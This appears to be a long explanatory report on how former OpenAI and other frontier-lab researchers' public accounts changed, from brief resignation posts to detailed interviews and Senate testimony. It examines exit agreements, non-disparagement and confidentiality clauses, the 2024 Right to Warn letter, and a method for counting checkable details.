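# How former AI lab researchers' accounts changed between their resignation statements and their later testimony

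## Exit agreements, confidentiality and what counts as a more specific account

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, a number of researchers have left these companies because they disagreed with how the companies handle AI's risks, and many have spoken publicly about it more than once. Their first statement is often a short post on the day they leave. Later accounts come in interviews, essays, court filings and testimony to lawmakers, and some include names, dates and numbers that the first statement lacked.

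In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, saying that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies themselves. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, said the charges felt thin, though the agreements might be the reason. The signatories may have known much more than their contracts let them say, or they may have had little more to tell. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the contracts forbid and a way to measure how detailed an account is.

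### What each restraint forbids

Suppose a researcher leaves Northgate, an invented company. When she joined, she signed a confidentiality agreement, which forbids her from disclosing the company's non-public information. She would breach it by writing "Northgate is training its next model on 60,000 chips in Ohio", even though the sentence doesn't criticize the company.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, including criticism that is true and reveals no secret. It rules out saying "Northgate's managers care more about beating their rivals than about safety", which any newspaper reader is free to say. Lawyers at Ogletree, a US employment law firm, point out that "disparaging" is much broader than "defamatory", and that many courts have held that a truthful statement can disparage.

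Employers usually put this clause in an exit agreement, a contract they offer to a departing employee. It is standard in layoffs, according to Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023), and employers usually offer severance pay in return for signing. At Google DeepMind, however, many London staff had to accept the clause to get the job, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), which draws on Washington Post reporting. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), Google says it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. Staff want the wording removed from old contracts too. One of them told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable,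 "the reason is to basically intimidate people", and a clause can keep people quiet even if it never reaches a court.

Press coverage often confuses confidentiality agreements with non-disparagement clauses. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* uses "NDA", short for non-disclosure agreement (another name for a confidentiality agreement), to describe DeepMind's non-disparagement clause. A report that a company has "dropped its NDAs" may therefore mean only that former staff can now criticize the company, and they may still be barred from disclosing confidential information.

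Some exit agreements also bar researchers from mentioning the agreement. A researcher bound by one may not even say "I can't discuss that, because of something I signed when I left", although this criticises nobody and reveals no technology. Foley's *Two Can Keep a Secret… If the Contract Holds Up* describes a common version in employment settlements, in which both sides promise not to discuss the agreement's terms or the reasons for the separation. Zuva, a contract-software vendor, reproduces one clause that came before the US labour board. It let the employee tell a spouse and professional advisers, and speak where a court or agency legally compelled her. OpenAI's exit agreement of early 2024 was stricter by the journalist Kelsey Piper's description, which Willison quotes, since merely acknowledging the agreement was a breach. Such clauses make a bland farewell very hard to interpret, because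 the writer cannot explain why it is bland.

Money can restrain former employees without forbidding any statement, by making it expensive to speak. Vested equity is a share in the company's value that the employee has already earned. If Northgate can cancel it when a leaver breaks the exit agreement or refuses to accept one, then even refusing to sign may cost the leaver money. Severance pay is less of a threat, because a leaver who turns it down is no poorer than before. Losing vested equity means giving up pay for work already done. The sums at the frontier labs are large. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at US$14 billion.

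Lifting one of these restraints leaves the others in force. For example, the sentence "Northgate hid its failed March test from the board" both criticizes the company and discloses non-public information, so a researcher whom Northgate released only from the non-disparagement clause still could not safely write it. The sentences outsiders would most like to read tend to do both. A release from non-disparagement alone would therefore probably produce harsher opinions more readily than new facts. The main exception is the exit agreement itself, which people can describe in detail once they are free to mention it.

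The signatories of the 2024 letter made the same distinction. In one clause they asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms and threats to vested benefits. In a separate clause on confidential information, they accepted that trade secrets deserve protection. OpenAI loosened its exit terms that year but kept its confidentiality rules. In autumn 2026 it fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026).

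Whether an agreement can restrict what a former employee says can depend on where she says it. According to the law firm Dorsey (2023), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, takes the view that no agreement can limit a former employee's right to testify in its own proceedings. That position covers only one agency and one kind of complaint.

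### Where former employees speak

The places where former researchers gave their accounts differ in how long an account can be, who picks the questions and what consequences a false statement can have. The legal entries below describe US federal practice.

| Forum | Room for detail | Who asks | Penalty for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | A few sentences, sometimes a few pages | Nobody | A defamation suit at most |
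| Press interview | Perhaps an hour of talk, of which a few lines reach print | A journalist | A defamation suit at most |
| Essay | No limit | Nobody | A defamation suit at most |
| Testimony to Congress | A written statement, about five minutes of speech, then questions | Lawmakers of both parties | Up to five years in prison for a knowing and material falsehood |
| Deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) | Up to seven hours in one day, unless the court or the parties extend it | Lawyers, mostly for the other side | Up to five years in prison for perjury |
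| Trial | Hours, occasionally days | Lawyers for both sides, in front of a judge | Up to five years in prison for perjury |

A person who writes a post or an essay can leave out whatever is awkward, risky or dull. An essay has more room for detail than a post. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI smarter than people, published one of 165 pages in June 2024. In a deposition, the lawyer will ask who was in the room, on what date, and whether there is an email. The witness generally has to answer unless a privilege applies, such as the one that protects advice from her own lawyer. Trial testimony is more restricted because an ordinary witness may testify only to matters within her personal knowledge, which excludes much of the office hearsay she might repeat in an interview. Lawyers help draft an amicus brief, a filing by people who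 are not parties to a lawsuit but want to inform the court, but it is closer to an essay because nobody is cross-examined on it.

The threat of punishment for false testimony discourages witnesses from inventing details, but it can also encourage them to answer "I don't recall." It does little to discourage vague claims, such as that a company had lost its way, because witnesses are unlikely to be prosecuted for them.

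Questions alone probably draw out detail. Psychologists who study lying have tested this with interviews in which a person first tells the story freely and then gets prompts, such as a request to tell it in reverse order. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* reports that truth tellers add more after the free account than liars do. So added detail under questioning isn't a sign that the speaker is making things up. It also isn't a sign that a contract had kept the speaker from saying more, because she may never have been asked before.

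### Counting checkable details

A checkable detail is a named event, person, date, number or document that an outsider could in principle confirm or refute. Research on police interviews uses the same idea. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* gives the example of a suspect who says she was on the number 25 bus, which is easier to investigate than a claim that she was alone in her kitchen. People who build automatic fact-checkers use a similar test. *VERISCORE* (2024) defines a verifiable claim as a single event or state, together with any time, place or other qualifier needed to identify it, and ignores advice and subjective opinion.

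A reader can compare a first statement with a later account by counting the checkable details in each, with repeated details counted only once. The departure itself does not count, since every first statement announces it. For each detail, the reader should also note whether the speaker saw or did the thing herself or heard about it from someone else, whether it was new to the public when she said it, and whether the employer disputes it.

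Here is the Northgate researcher on the day she leaves:

> After three years at Northgate I am leaving. I no longer believe the company puts safety first, and I hope it changes course.

And here she is a year later:

> On 12 March 2025 I sent Dana Ruiz, the head of safety, a memo. Our new model, Heron, had failed 11 of 40 runs in my sabotage test. A colleague told me that Ruiz showed the memo to the board. The company released Heron anyway.

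The first statement has one checkable detail, the three years, which anyone could have found on her public profile. The rest describes her beliefs and hopes. The later account has six checkable details. Northgate might reply that the model failed only 2 runs and decline to comment on anything else.

| Detail in the later account | First-hand | New to the public | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date, 12 March 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
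| Dana Ruiz as the recipient | Yes | Yes | No |
| The memo | Yes | Yes | No |
| 11 failures in 40 runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruiz showing the memo to the board | No | Yes | No |
| The release of Heron | Yes | No | No |

Four of the six are both first-hand and new, and Northgate contests one of those four. This describes the change far better than "she became more outspoken", because her opinion of the company may not have changed.

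The table does not count the anonymous colleague, because readers of an essay cannot ask who it was. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* does count an unnamed friend or neighbour, as a checkable detail of lower resolution, because the police can ask. A job title that only one person holds counts the same as a name.

Real statements can be hard to classify. In the New York Times article that accompanied the 2024 letter, Platformer could find only one specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, which was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Whether this happened can be checked, but the wording makes the claim second-hand, and the denial came from Microsoft, not OpenAI.

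The counts are also less exact than a table makes them look. A stricter reader might list the sabotage test as a separate event and reach seven. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, show that such splitting has no natural end. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York breaks into one claim per state, and then into smaller ones, down to the claim that California exists. They also had three people label whether each of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, which is easier than counting claims. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the labellers scored 0.44 in their first practice round and 0.72 in the final one. A difference of one or two details between statements therefore means very little, though a difference between one and twenty would remain under any reasonable way of counting.

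A specific claim can be false. If Northgate is right that Heron failed only two runs, the researcher's later account still contains six checkable details, but one of them is false. Specificity does have some connection with honesty. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues) pooled experiments with 1,532 participants and found that truth tellers gave more verifiable details than liars, by 0.42 of a standard deviation. If the counts are normally distributed, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more verifiable details than a randomly chosen liar about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. That difference is too small to settle any single case, and the participants were not ex-employees in a dispute with a company. The review *Verbal Lie Detection* notes that listeners tend to believe richly detailed accounts, so a detailed false account can be more convincing than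 a vague true one. Checkable details let other people test an account, but they may have to wait to do so here, because the memo to Ruiz is on Northgate's servers and an outsider might see it only if a court orders the company to produce it.

Finally, a longer text has more room for detail. The farewell post has one checkable detail in 23 words, or about four per hundred. The later account is denser as well as longer, with six in 45 words, or about thirteen per hundred. A 5,000-word essay with 200 checkable details would be no more specific per word than the farewell post, but it would give a fact-checker two hundred times as much to check. Both figures are useful, but the rate means little for a text of two sentences, where one more date would double it.

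## First statements and exit agreements, April to July 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's futures and governance team, quit in April 2024. He wrote in a one-line post that he had left OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of ...", or artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Outsiders could check nothing in the post except that he had left.

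William Saunders had resigned two months before him, on 15 February, but announced it only in early May, on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In his post, under the name William_S, he mostly lists his work at OpenAI. He spent three years on the alignment team, which later became the superalignment team. He worked on using language models to find mistakes in other language models, and developed an idea of Nick Cammarata's into a method for explaining what goes on inside a model. He then managed four people, whose work led to the transformer debugger, an open-source tool. When readers asked why he had resigned and why he was announcing it now, he replied, "No comment."

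Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced his departure on 14 May. Six months earlier he had joined other board members in firing the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then backed Altman's return. He had been mostly absent from the company since. He mentioned none of this in his farewell. He wrote that OpenAI's trajectory had been "nothing short of miraculous" and that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally and would share details in due time.

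Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, announced his own exit by writing "I resigned." On 17 May he explained why in a thread. He praised his team and listed its research, then wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He said that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the computing power its experiments needed. The most quoted line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

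| Statement | Date (2024) | Checkable details | Of these, about OpenAI's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's line | April | 0 | 0 |
| Saunders's post | Early May | 7 | 0 |
| Sutskever's farewell | 14 May | 3 | 0 |
| Leike's "I resigned" | Mid-May | 0 | 0 |
| Leike's thread | 17 May | 8 | 1 |

Saunders's seven details are his years at the company, the team and what became of it, the three projects, the size of his own team and the date he resigned. Sutskever gave his almost ten years there, the names of the three people running the company, and Jakub Pachocki's appointment to lead research. Leike gave his last day, his job titles, his roughly three years of service, four lines of published research, and the shortage of compute. Another reader could merge or split some of these details and get different counts. The last column depends much less on those choices and is more useful here.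 A count can be high even if every detail is about the person's own career. Saunders published almost as many details as Leike but gave no hint of why he had left.

### The compute claim

Leike's remark about compute is therefore the only checkable claim any of the four made about OpenAI's behaviour in these statements. He gave no number and didn't mention OpenAI's public promise to his team. In July 2023, the company had said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment, over four years.

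Others supplied details within a week. A running log on LessWrong, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, records that TechCrunch reported on the same day, citing a source on the team, that OpenAI had often denied the team's requests for compute. Fortune (2024) soon referred to news that the company had failed to provide what it promised. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on 18 May in such general terms that the log describes the reply as one that "doesn't really say anything". Leike's claim was first-hand and new, and it held up well when reporters looked into it. But the specific detail, that OpenAI had promised a set percentage and not delivered it, came from the company's own announcement and from journalists' sources.

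If "I resigned" counts as his first statement, Leike's account went from no details to eight in about three days. Release from a contract can't explain the change, because OpenAI didn't start releasing anyone until the following week. His employment status may explain it. Leike wrote in the later thread that the previous day had been his last, so he was still an employee when he posted "I resigned".

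Since then he seems to have added nothing of substance about OpenAI in public, though it's hard to be sure. If so, his account didn't grow after OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement terms. He may have said everything he wanted to say, and anything more specific about compute would probably have meant disclosing confidential figures. Joining Anthropic, a direct competitor, before the end of May may also have discouraged him, because he had a new research team to build there and attacks on his old employer would have looked self-interested.

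### What the exit papers required

On the day of Leike's thread, Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which gave a reason for former employees' general silence. Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to people who left. It barred them from criticizing the company for life, and anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity. On 22 May, Vox published a second article and copies of the documents.

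OpenAI sent people who resigned a letter and a contract called the General Release (OpenAI, 2024). According to the letter, they had to sign "a release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep their vested units, the form that equity takes at OpenAI. The contract's terms went well beyond an ordinary release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over past events.

| Paragraph | What the leaver accepts |
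|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps her vested equity. OpenAI offers nothing else in return. |
| 6 | She gives up every legal claim that the law lets a person give up, including claims for retaliation against whistleblowers. |
| 10 | She keeps the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". |
| 11 | If she breaks the agreement, she owes damages and legal fees, and OpenAI can recover the equity. |
| 12 | She keeps OpenAI's confidential information secret, and the confidentiality agreement she signed when hired stays in force. |
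| 14 | She makes no disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone. |
| 20 | Disputes go to private arbitration in San Francisco instead of a court. |
| 24 | The offer lapses unless she signs within seven days. |

Paragraph 14, the non-disparagement clause, has no end date, which is why Piper described it as lifelong. It covers statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no exemption for true ones. One could argue that measured, factual criticism is not calculated to harm anyone. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later headed research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, signed the agreement on roughly that understanding. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post of 30 May 2024, she wrote that a stricter reading had seemed to her too absurd to be what the clause meant.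 She had since received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, but a departing employee with a week to decide and no lawyer could hardly count on that.

The secrecy clause is slightly narrower than Piper's summary of it. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation, but paragraph 10 of this version covers "the terms and monetary settlement amount". A person who said only "I signed something when I left" might not have broken it, but saying "I can't criticize OpenAI" would have disclosed a term. A departing employee could tell her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, but she was liable if a relative told a friend.

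Paragraph 12 received a small share of the press coverage, but it is important to this subject. Its examples of proprietary information include "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies", as well as trade secrets and computer programs. These categories cover nearly everything a safety researcher might want to describe, including how much compute her team received.

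Paragraph 5 of the contract still allowed a departing employee to file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations, but she had to waive any money that resulted. Waivers of this kind figured in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that summer. Paragraph 14 also exempted anyone obeying a valid order from a court or government agency, provided she notified OpenAI's human resources department in writing, so someone who had signed could still answer a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Voluntary testimony to Congress seems less protected, since paragraph 5 mentioned only agencies.

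### How OpenAI got people to sign

The letter threatened the equity of people who refused to sign, and paragraph 11 threatened the equity of people who signed and then talked. According to Vox, OpenAI also pressured people who hesitated. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days", although the letter allowed 60. A second employee, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

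After one man declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped writing about cancelling his units and told him instead that without a signature he couldn't take part in future tender offers. Because OpenAI is a private company, its staff can't sell their units on a stock exchange and have to wait for a sale that the company arranges. Someone shut out of every such sale can't turn the equity into money but still owns it, so OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's units away.

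Vox found that most former employees gave in and signed, but nobody outside the company knows how many. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* says the number may be over 500. That figure comes from a list of former staff, so it is closer to an upper estimate than to a count of signatures. The paper also identifies people the agreement had never covered. Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger either had not signed it or had never received it. Geoffrey Irving, who left before any of his equity vested, had no such agreement. A person who left OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a non-profit, had signed a non-disparagement clause with no equity attached.

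Kokotajlo received the agreement and refused it. He explained this in comments under a LessWrong post by simeon_c, who had proposed that donors make up some of his loss. He wrote that he had taken on no new obligations when he left, but that he had signed something when he joined and was "still under confidentiality obligations". He thought the equity he had given up was worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another reader asked how he had calculated the percentage, his answer showed that the total included the equity, so he had given up about $85 for every $15 the family still had.

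His case counts against the idea that first statements are vague because of non-disparagement terms. He had given up a very large sum to stay free to criticize OpenAI, yet he published only one line, with nothing checkable in it. He gave two reasons in the same comments. He wrote "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet", and he said he was a little scared of media attention. By 17 May he was talking to Vox, and the log on LessWrong preserves his statement that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". This was harsher than the April line but still contained no event, date or number. The checkable details he gave that month were about the exit agreement, the one subject he was much freer to discuss than his former colleagues because he had refused to sign.

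The agreement fits Saunders's case better. A person bound by paragraphs 10 and 14 would have had good reason to write "No comment", and readers immediately guessed that this was why he did. But a cautious person with no such contract might have written the same thing, so we can't tell from the post alone which explanation is right. Four months later he described OpenAI's shortcomings to a Senate subcommittee.

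Sutskever's farewell is harder to interpret. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* called it "anodyne" and pointed to the exit agreement as a possible reason. The agreement would explain why he didn't criticize the company, but not why he praised it, since a non-disparagement clause doesn't oblige anyone to say he is confident that the company will build safe AGI. He may have meant it, or he may have been being gracious to people he had worked with for almost a decade. He didn't describe the November 2023 dispute in detail until lawyers deposed him in 2025.

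### The release, 17 to 23 May

OpenAI first denied the threat, then withdrew it six days later. Just after Piper's article appeared on Friday 17 May, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources inside the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

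Altman responded the next day, writing that "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it, apologized, and added that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said any former employee who was worried about having signed one of the old agreements could contact him, and the company would "fix that too". Former employees who wanted to speak freely therefore had to tell him so individually first.

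The documents Vox published on 22 May made it harder to believe that Altman had not known about the provision. His signature, dated 10 April 2023, was on the incorporation papers of the company that holds staff equity. Those papers allowed OpenAI to cancel vested units or block their sale. Jason Kwon, who had signed the exit letter, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later swore in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Whoever is right, former employees were about to receive a promise from managers whose account of these papers was in doubt.

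That evening OpenAI sent Vox a fuller statement, saying it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". OpenAI sent the letters to former staff on Thursday 23 May. In one seen by CNBC (2024), OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". This applied "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", so it covered people who had refused to sign. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had expected to lose.

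CNBC also reported that OpenAI would not enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms a former employee had signed. Non-solicitation terms bar former employees from recruiting their old colleagues or approaching the company's clients. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release applied to "a majority" of past employees.

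OpenAI did not release former employees whose non-disparagement clauses were mutual, meaning that OpenAI also could not disparage them. People usually need bargaining power to get such terms, so those not released were likely senior. Piper wrote on LessWrong soon afterwards that they included Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI employees who lead Anthropic. If she is right about Sutskever, the best-known of the four was still bound by a non-disparagement clause after OpenAI had publicly dropped such clauses for others.

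Some people doubted that the letters had reached everyone else. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found only five former employees who had publicly confirmed their release, and concluded that OpenAI had probably left some people out. Piper disagreed, and she was better placed to know. About six people she had interviewed before the release later told her that they had received it, and many others had since confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed a one-sided clause after 2019 and not heard from the company. Those who had signed earlier did not always get a letter, but could get released if they wrote to human resources. OpenAI would also have been taking a strange risk by secretly keeping hundreds of people bound while reporters were looking for such cases.

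The secrecy clause was another reason for so few public confirmations, as the person who had left in 2017 described under the same post. The email released them only "from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". They read this as allowing them to criticize OpenAI but not to mention that they had ever been barred from doing so. They asked human resources for permission to disclose the old agreement and got it, though they acknowledged that asking might have been unusually pedantic.

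OpenAI told some other former employees more broadly that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". That wording would seem to cover the secrecy clause as well, but OpenAI's intention could change. Barnes, who got only the narrower release, pointed out that her agreement could be modified only in writing signed by both parties, whereas she had received an informal email. The letters, as reported, also did not promise that critics could take part in future tender offers. OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

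The promise not to enforce the General Release did not affect the confidentiality agreement each person had made when hired, because paragraph 12 of the release described that agreement as a separate contract. For someone like Barnes, the confidentiality agreement was the larger restraint. She listed what had kept her and other researchers from criticizing AI companies openly, and put confidentiality first, because any criticism based on what a person has seen inside a company may disclose something confidential. In her view, a non-disparagement clause makes a difference only to criticism based on public information. She listed second the informal ways a company can make life harder for its critics, such as being less keen to collaborate with them or treating their friends on the staff badly. Her third reason was that many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts. She wrote that the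 threat to her equity had never affected her decisions, and that she was fairly sure it hadn't occurred to her that OpenAI could take the equity back.

That is one person's recollection, and she had sold all her equity the year before. Former employees who still held units told Vox that they were nervous about retaliation even after Altman's apology, and both accounts can be accurate. Still, her list suggests that the letters of 23 May removed a smaller obstacle for people with inside knowledge than the headlines implied.

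### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In July 2024, after LessWrong users began asking about them, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the site that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity. He said the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them from its standard paperwork since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against signatories who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company.

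McCandlish added that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that their agreement had been "very explicit that I could not discuss the existence or terms", though Anthropic had since released them from it. Another commenter called McCandlish's wording a lie. McCandlish then clarified that the company was not denying it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that people could now talk about having signed one, whatever the text had said. Anthropic would still honour mutual agreements, the same exception OpenAI had made.

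On paper, this concession was narrower than OpenAI's because it covered only concerns about safety. A former employee who wanted to criticize Anthropic's lobbying would have had to judge whether that counted as a safety concern. But employees who refused to sign risked losing severance pay, not vested equity, and companies generally pay severance only to people they dismiss or lay off. One employee who had left in mid-2023 reported that Anthropic had offered no such agreement. McCandlish was asked whether people who resigned had ever received one, and if the usual practice held, few had. In that case, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in protest would have had no non-disparagement clause to be released from, only the confidentiality agreement signed on joining.

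## Interviews, an open letter and Senate testimony, June to September 2024

Twelve days after OpenAI sent its release letters, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and eleven other current and former lab employees signed an open letter. Neither man's first statement had contained anything about OpenAI's conduct that an outsider could check. Both gave interviews that summer, and Saunders testified before the Senate in September. Their accounts grew more specific, but the timing doesn't match the release letters very well. Kokotajlo had never signed an exit agreement, and Saunders seems to have held back his most specific claims until late August and September.

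### The Right to Warn letter

Seven of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June gave their names. Five of them had left OpenAI: Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked there and was the only current employee of a frontier lab to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

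The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, that the current employees feared retaliation. It is less clear why the two former employees stayed anonymous, since OpenAI could no longer fire them and had just told most former staff that they were free to criticize it. They may have worried about selling their equity, their next job or their confidentiality agreements, or they may not have wanted reporters to call.

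The signatories argued that frontier labs have private information about what their models can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. In 2024 the labs had only weak duties to share this with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Employees could have disclosed it, but the signatories wrote that their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Whistleblower law offered little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

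If an engineer learned that her employer had skipped a safety test before releasing a model, she would have had no violation to report, because no federal law required the test. The company could have fired or sued her for describing what happened. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, making the same point to senators that September. She said a worried employee has to guess whether a concern is financial enough for the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect them. OpenAI whistleblowers did complain to the commission in July, but about the company's contracts, which they said violated federal law. They had no such legal route for complaints about the safety of the models.

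The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff criticize them openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
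4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle goes much further than the others because it would protect people who breach confidentiality. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

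Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that this would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary. He predicted that colleagues would then leave them out of sensitive meetings, so the people best placed to warn the public would learn less. He also argued that lab employees had always been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, provided they kept the company's secrets. Achiam and the signatories disagreed about whether that rule was good, but both described confidentiality as the main restraint on people still working at OpenAI.

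OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous hotline. According to a letter to Sam Altman dated 8 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2024), OpenAI had told another group of senators that it opened the hotline, called the Integrity Line, in March and that its staff handbook allowed reports to any government agency. These measures partly meet the second principle, but a company hotline is not a channel to a regulator or an independent body. In the letter, the lawmakers asked Altman how many of the hotline's reports had ever reached his board.

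The open letter contains no event, date or number from inside any lab. This doesn't prove that contracts kept the signatories from saying more, because a person could sign without holding anything back. Nanda explained that when he signed, he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he had worked before. He wanted the protection to exist before anyone needed it.

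### Kokotajlo in June and August

Kokotajlo helped to organise the letter and was its main spokesman in the press. He told the Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. Platformer found only one specific complaint in his interview, the second-hand one about Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in Bing. The lawmakers noted in their August letter that Microsoft had since reversed its denial, so the detail that had looked weakest in June turned out to have substance.

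Platformer's count was also slightly too strict. Kokotajlo told the Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and to spend more time and resources guarding against AI's risks. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. This first-hand account could in principle be checked, since it named a person and a year, but only Altman could confirm it unless one of them had written something down.

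In August he added numbers to his account, estimating that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), which reported the estimate, named ten of the about fourteen people who had left. They were Sutskever, Leike and eight others who had left recently, including the co-founder John Schulman. Readers could confirm most of these departures from public profiles.

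The figure of 30 is harder to verify because it depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he must have learned of the later departures from other people or from the news. He said the departures were not coordinated, that people were "sort of individually giving up", and that he could not speak to everyone's reasons. He also told Goldman that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, so OpenAI's safety research may have shrunk less than its headcount did.

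He gave the least detail for his most serious claims in that interview. He described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. He did not name any paper that OpenAI had blocked or anyone who had blocked one. He said he had no access to behind-the-scenes information about the power of Altman and Greg Brockman after the board crisis of November 2023. OpenAI gave Goldman almost the same statement it had given the Times in June, and did not address the numbers.

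He had no non-disparagement clause when he said all this. In April he had written that he wasn't sure what he would want to say yet. By June he had a campaign to promote and reporters were asking him questions. In August he had another occasion to speak, because California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He and Saunders had just written to its sponsor that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". These occasions explain the timing of his statements much better than any contract does.

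Repetition could also make one person's words look like a group's. The August letter to Altman says the open letter's signatories announced that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". That wording doesn't appear in the open letter, but it closely resembles the single line that Kokotajlo posted in April.

### Aschenbrenner's account of his firing

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. He gave his account of the firing in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on 4 June, the same day as the open letter and Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay.

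He said the trouble started with an internal memo he had written, which argued that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with board members. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claim that human resources then gave him a formal warning. The memo had warned that the Chinese Communist Party might steal "key algorithmic secrets". Futurism reported that, according to him, human resources called this concern "racist" and "unconstructive".

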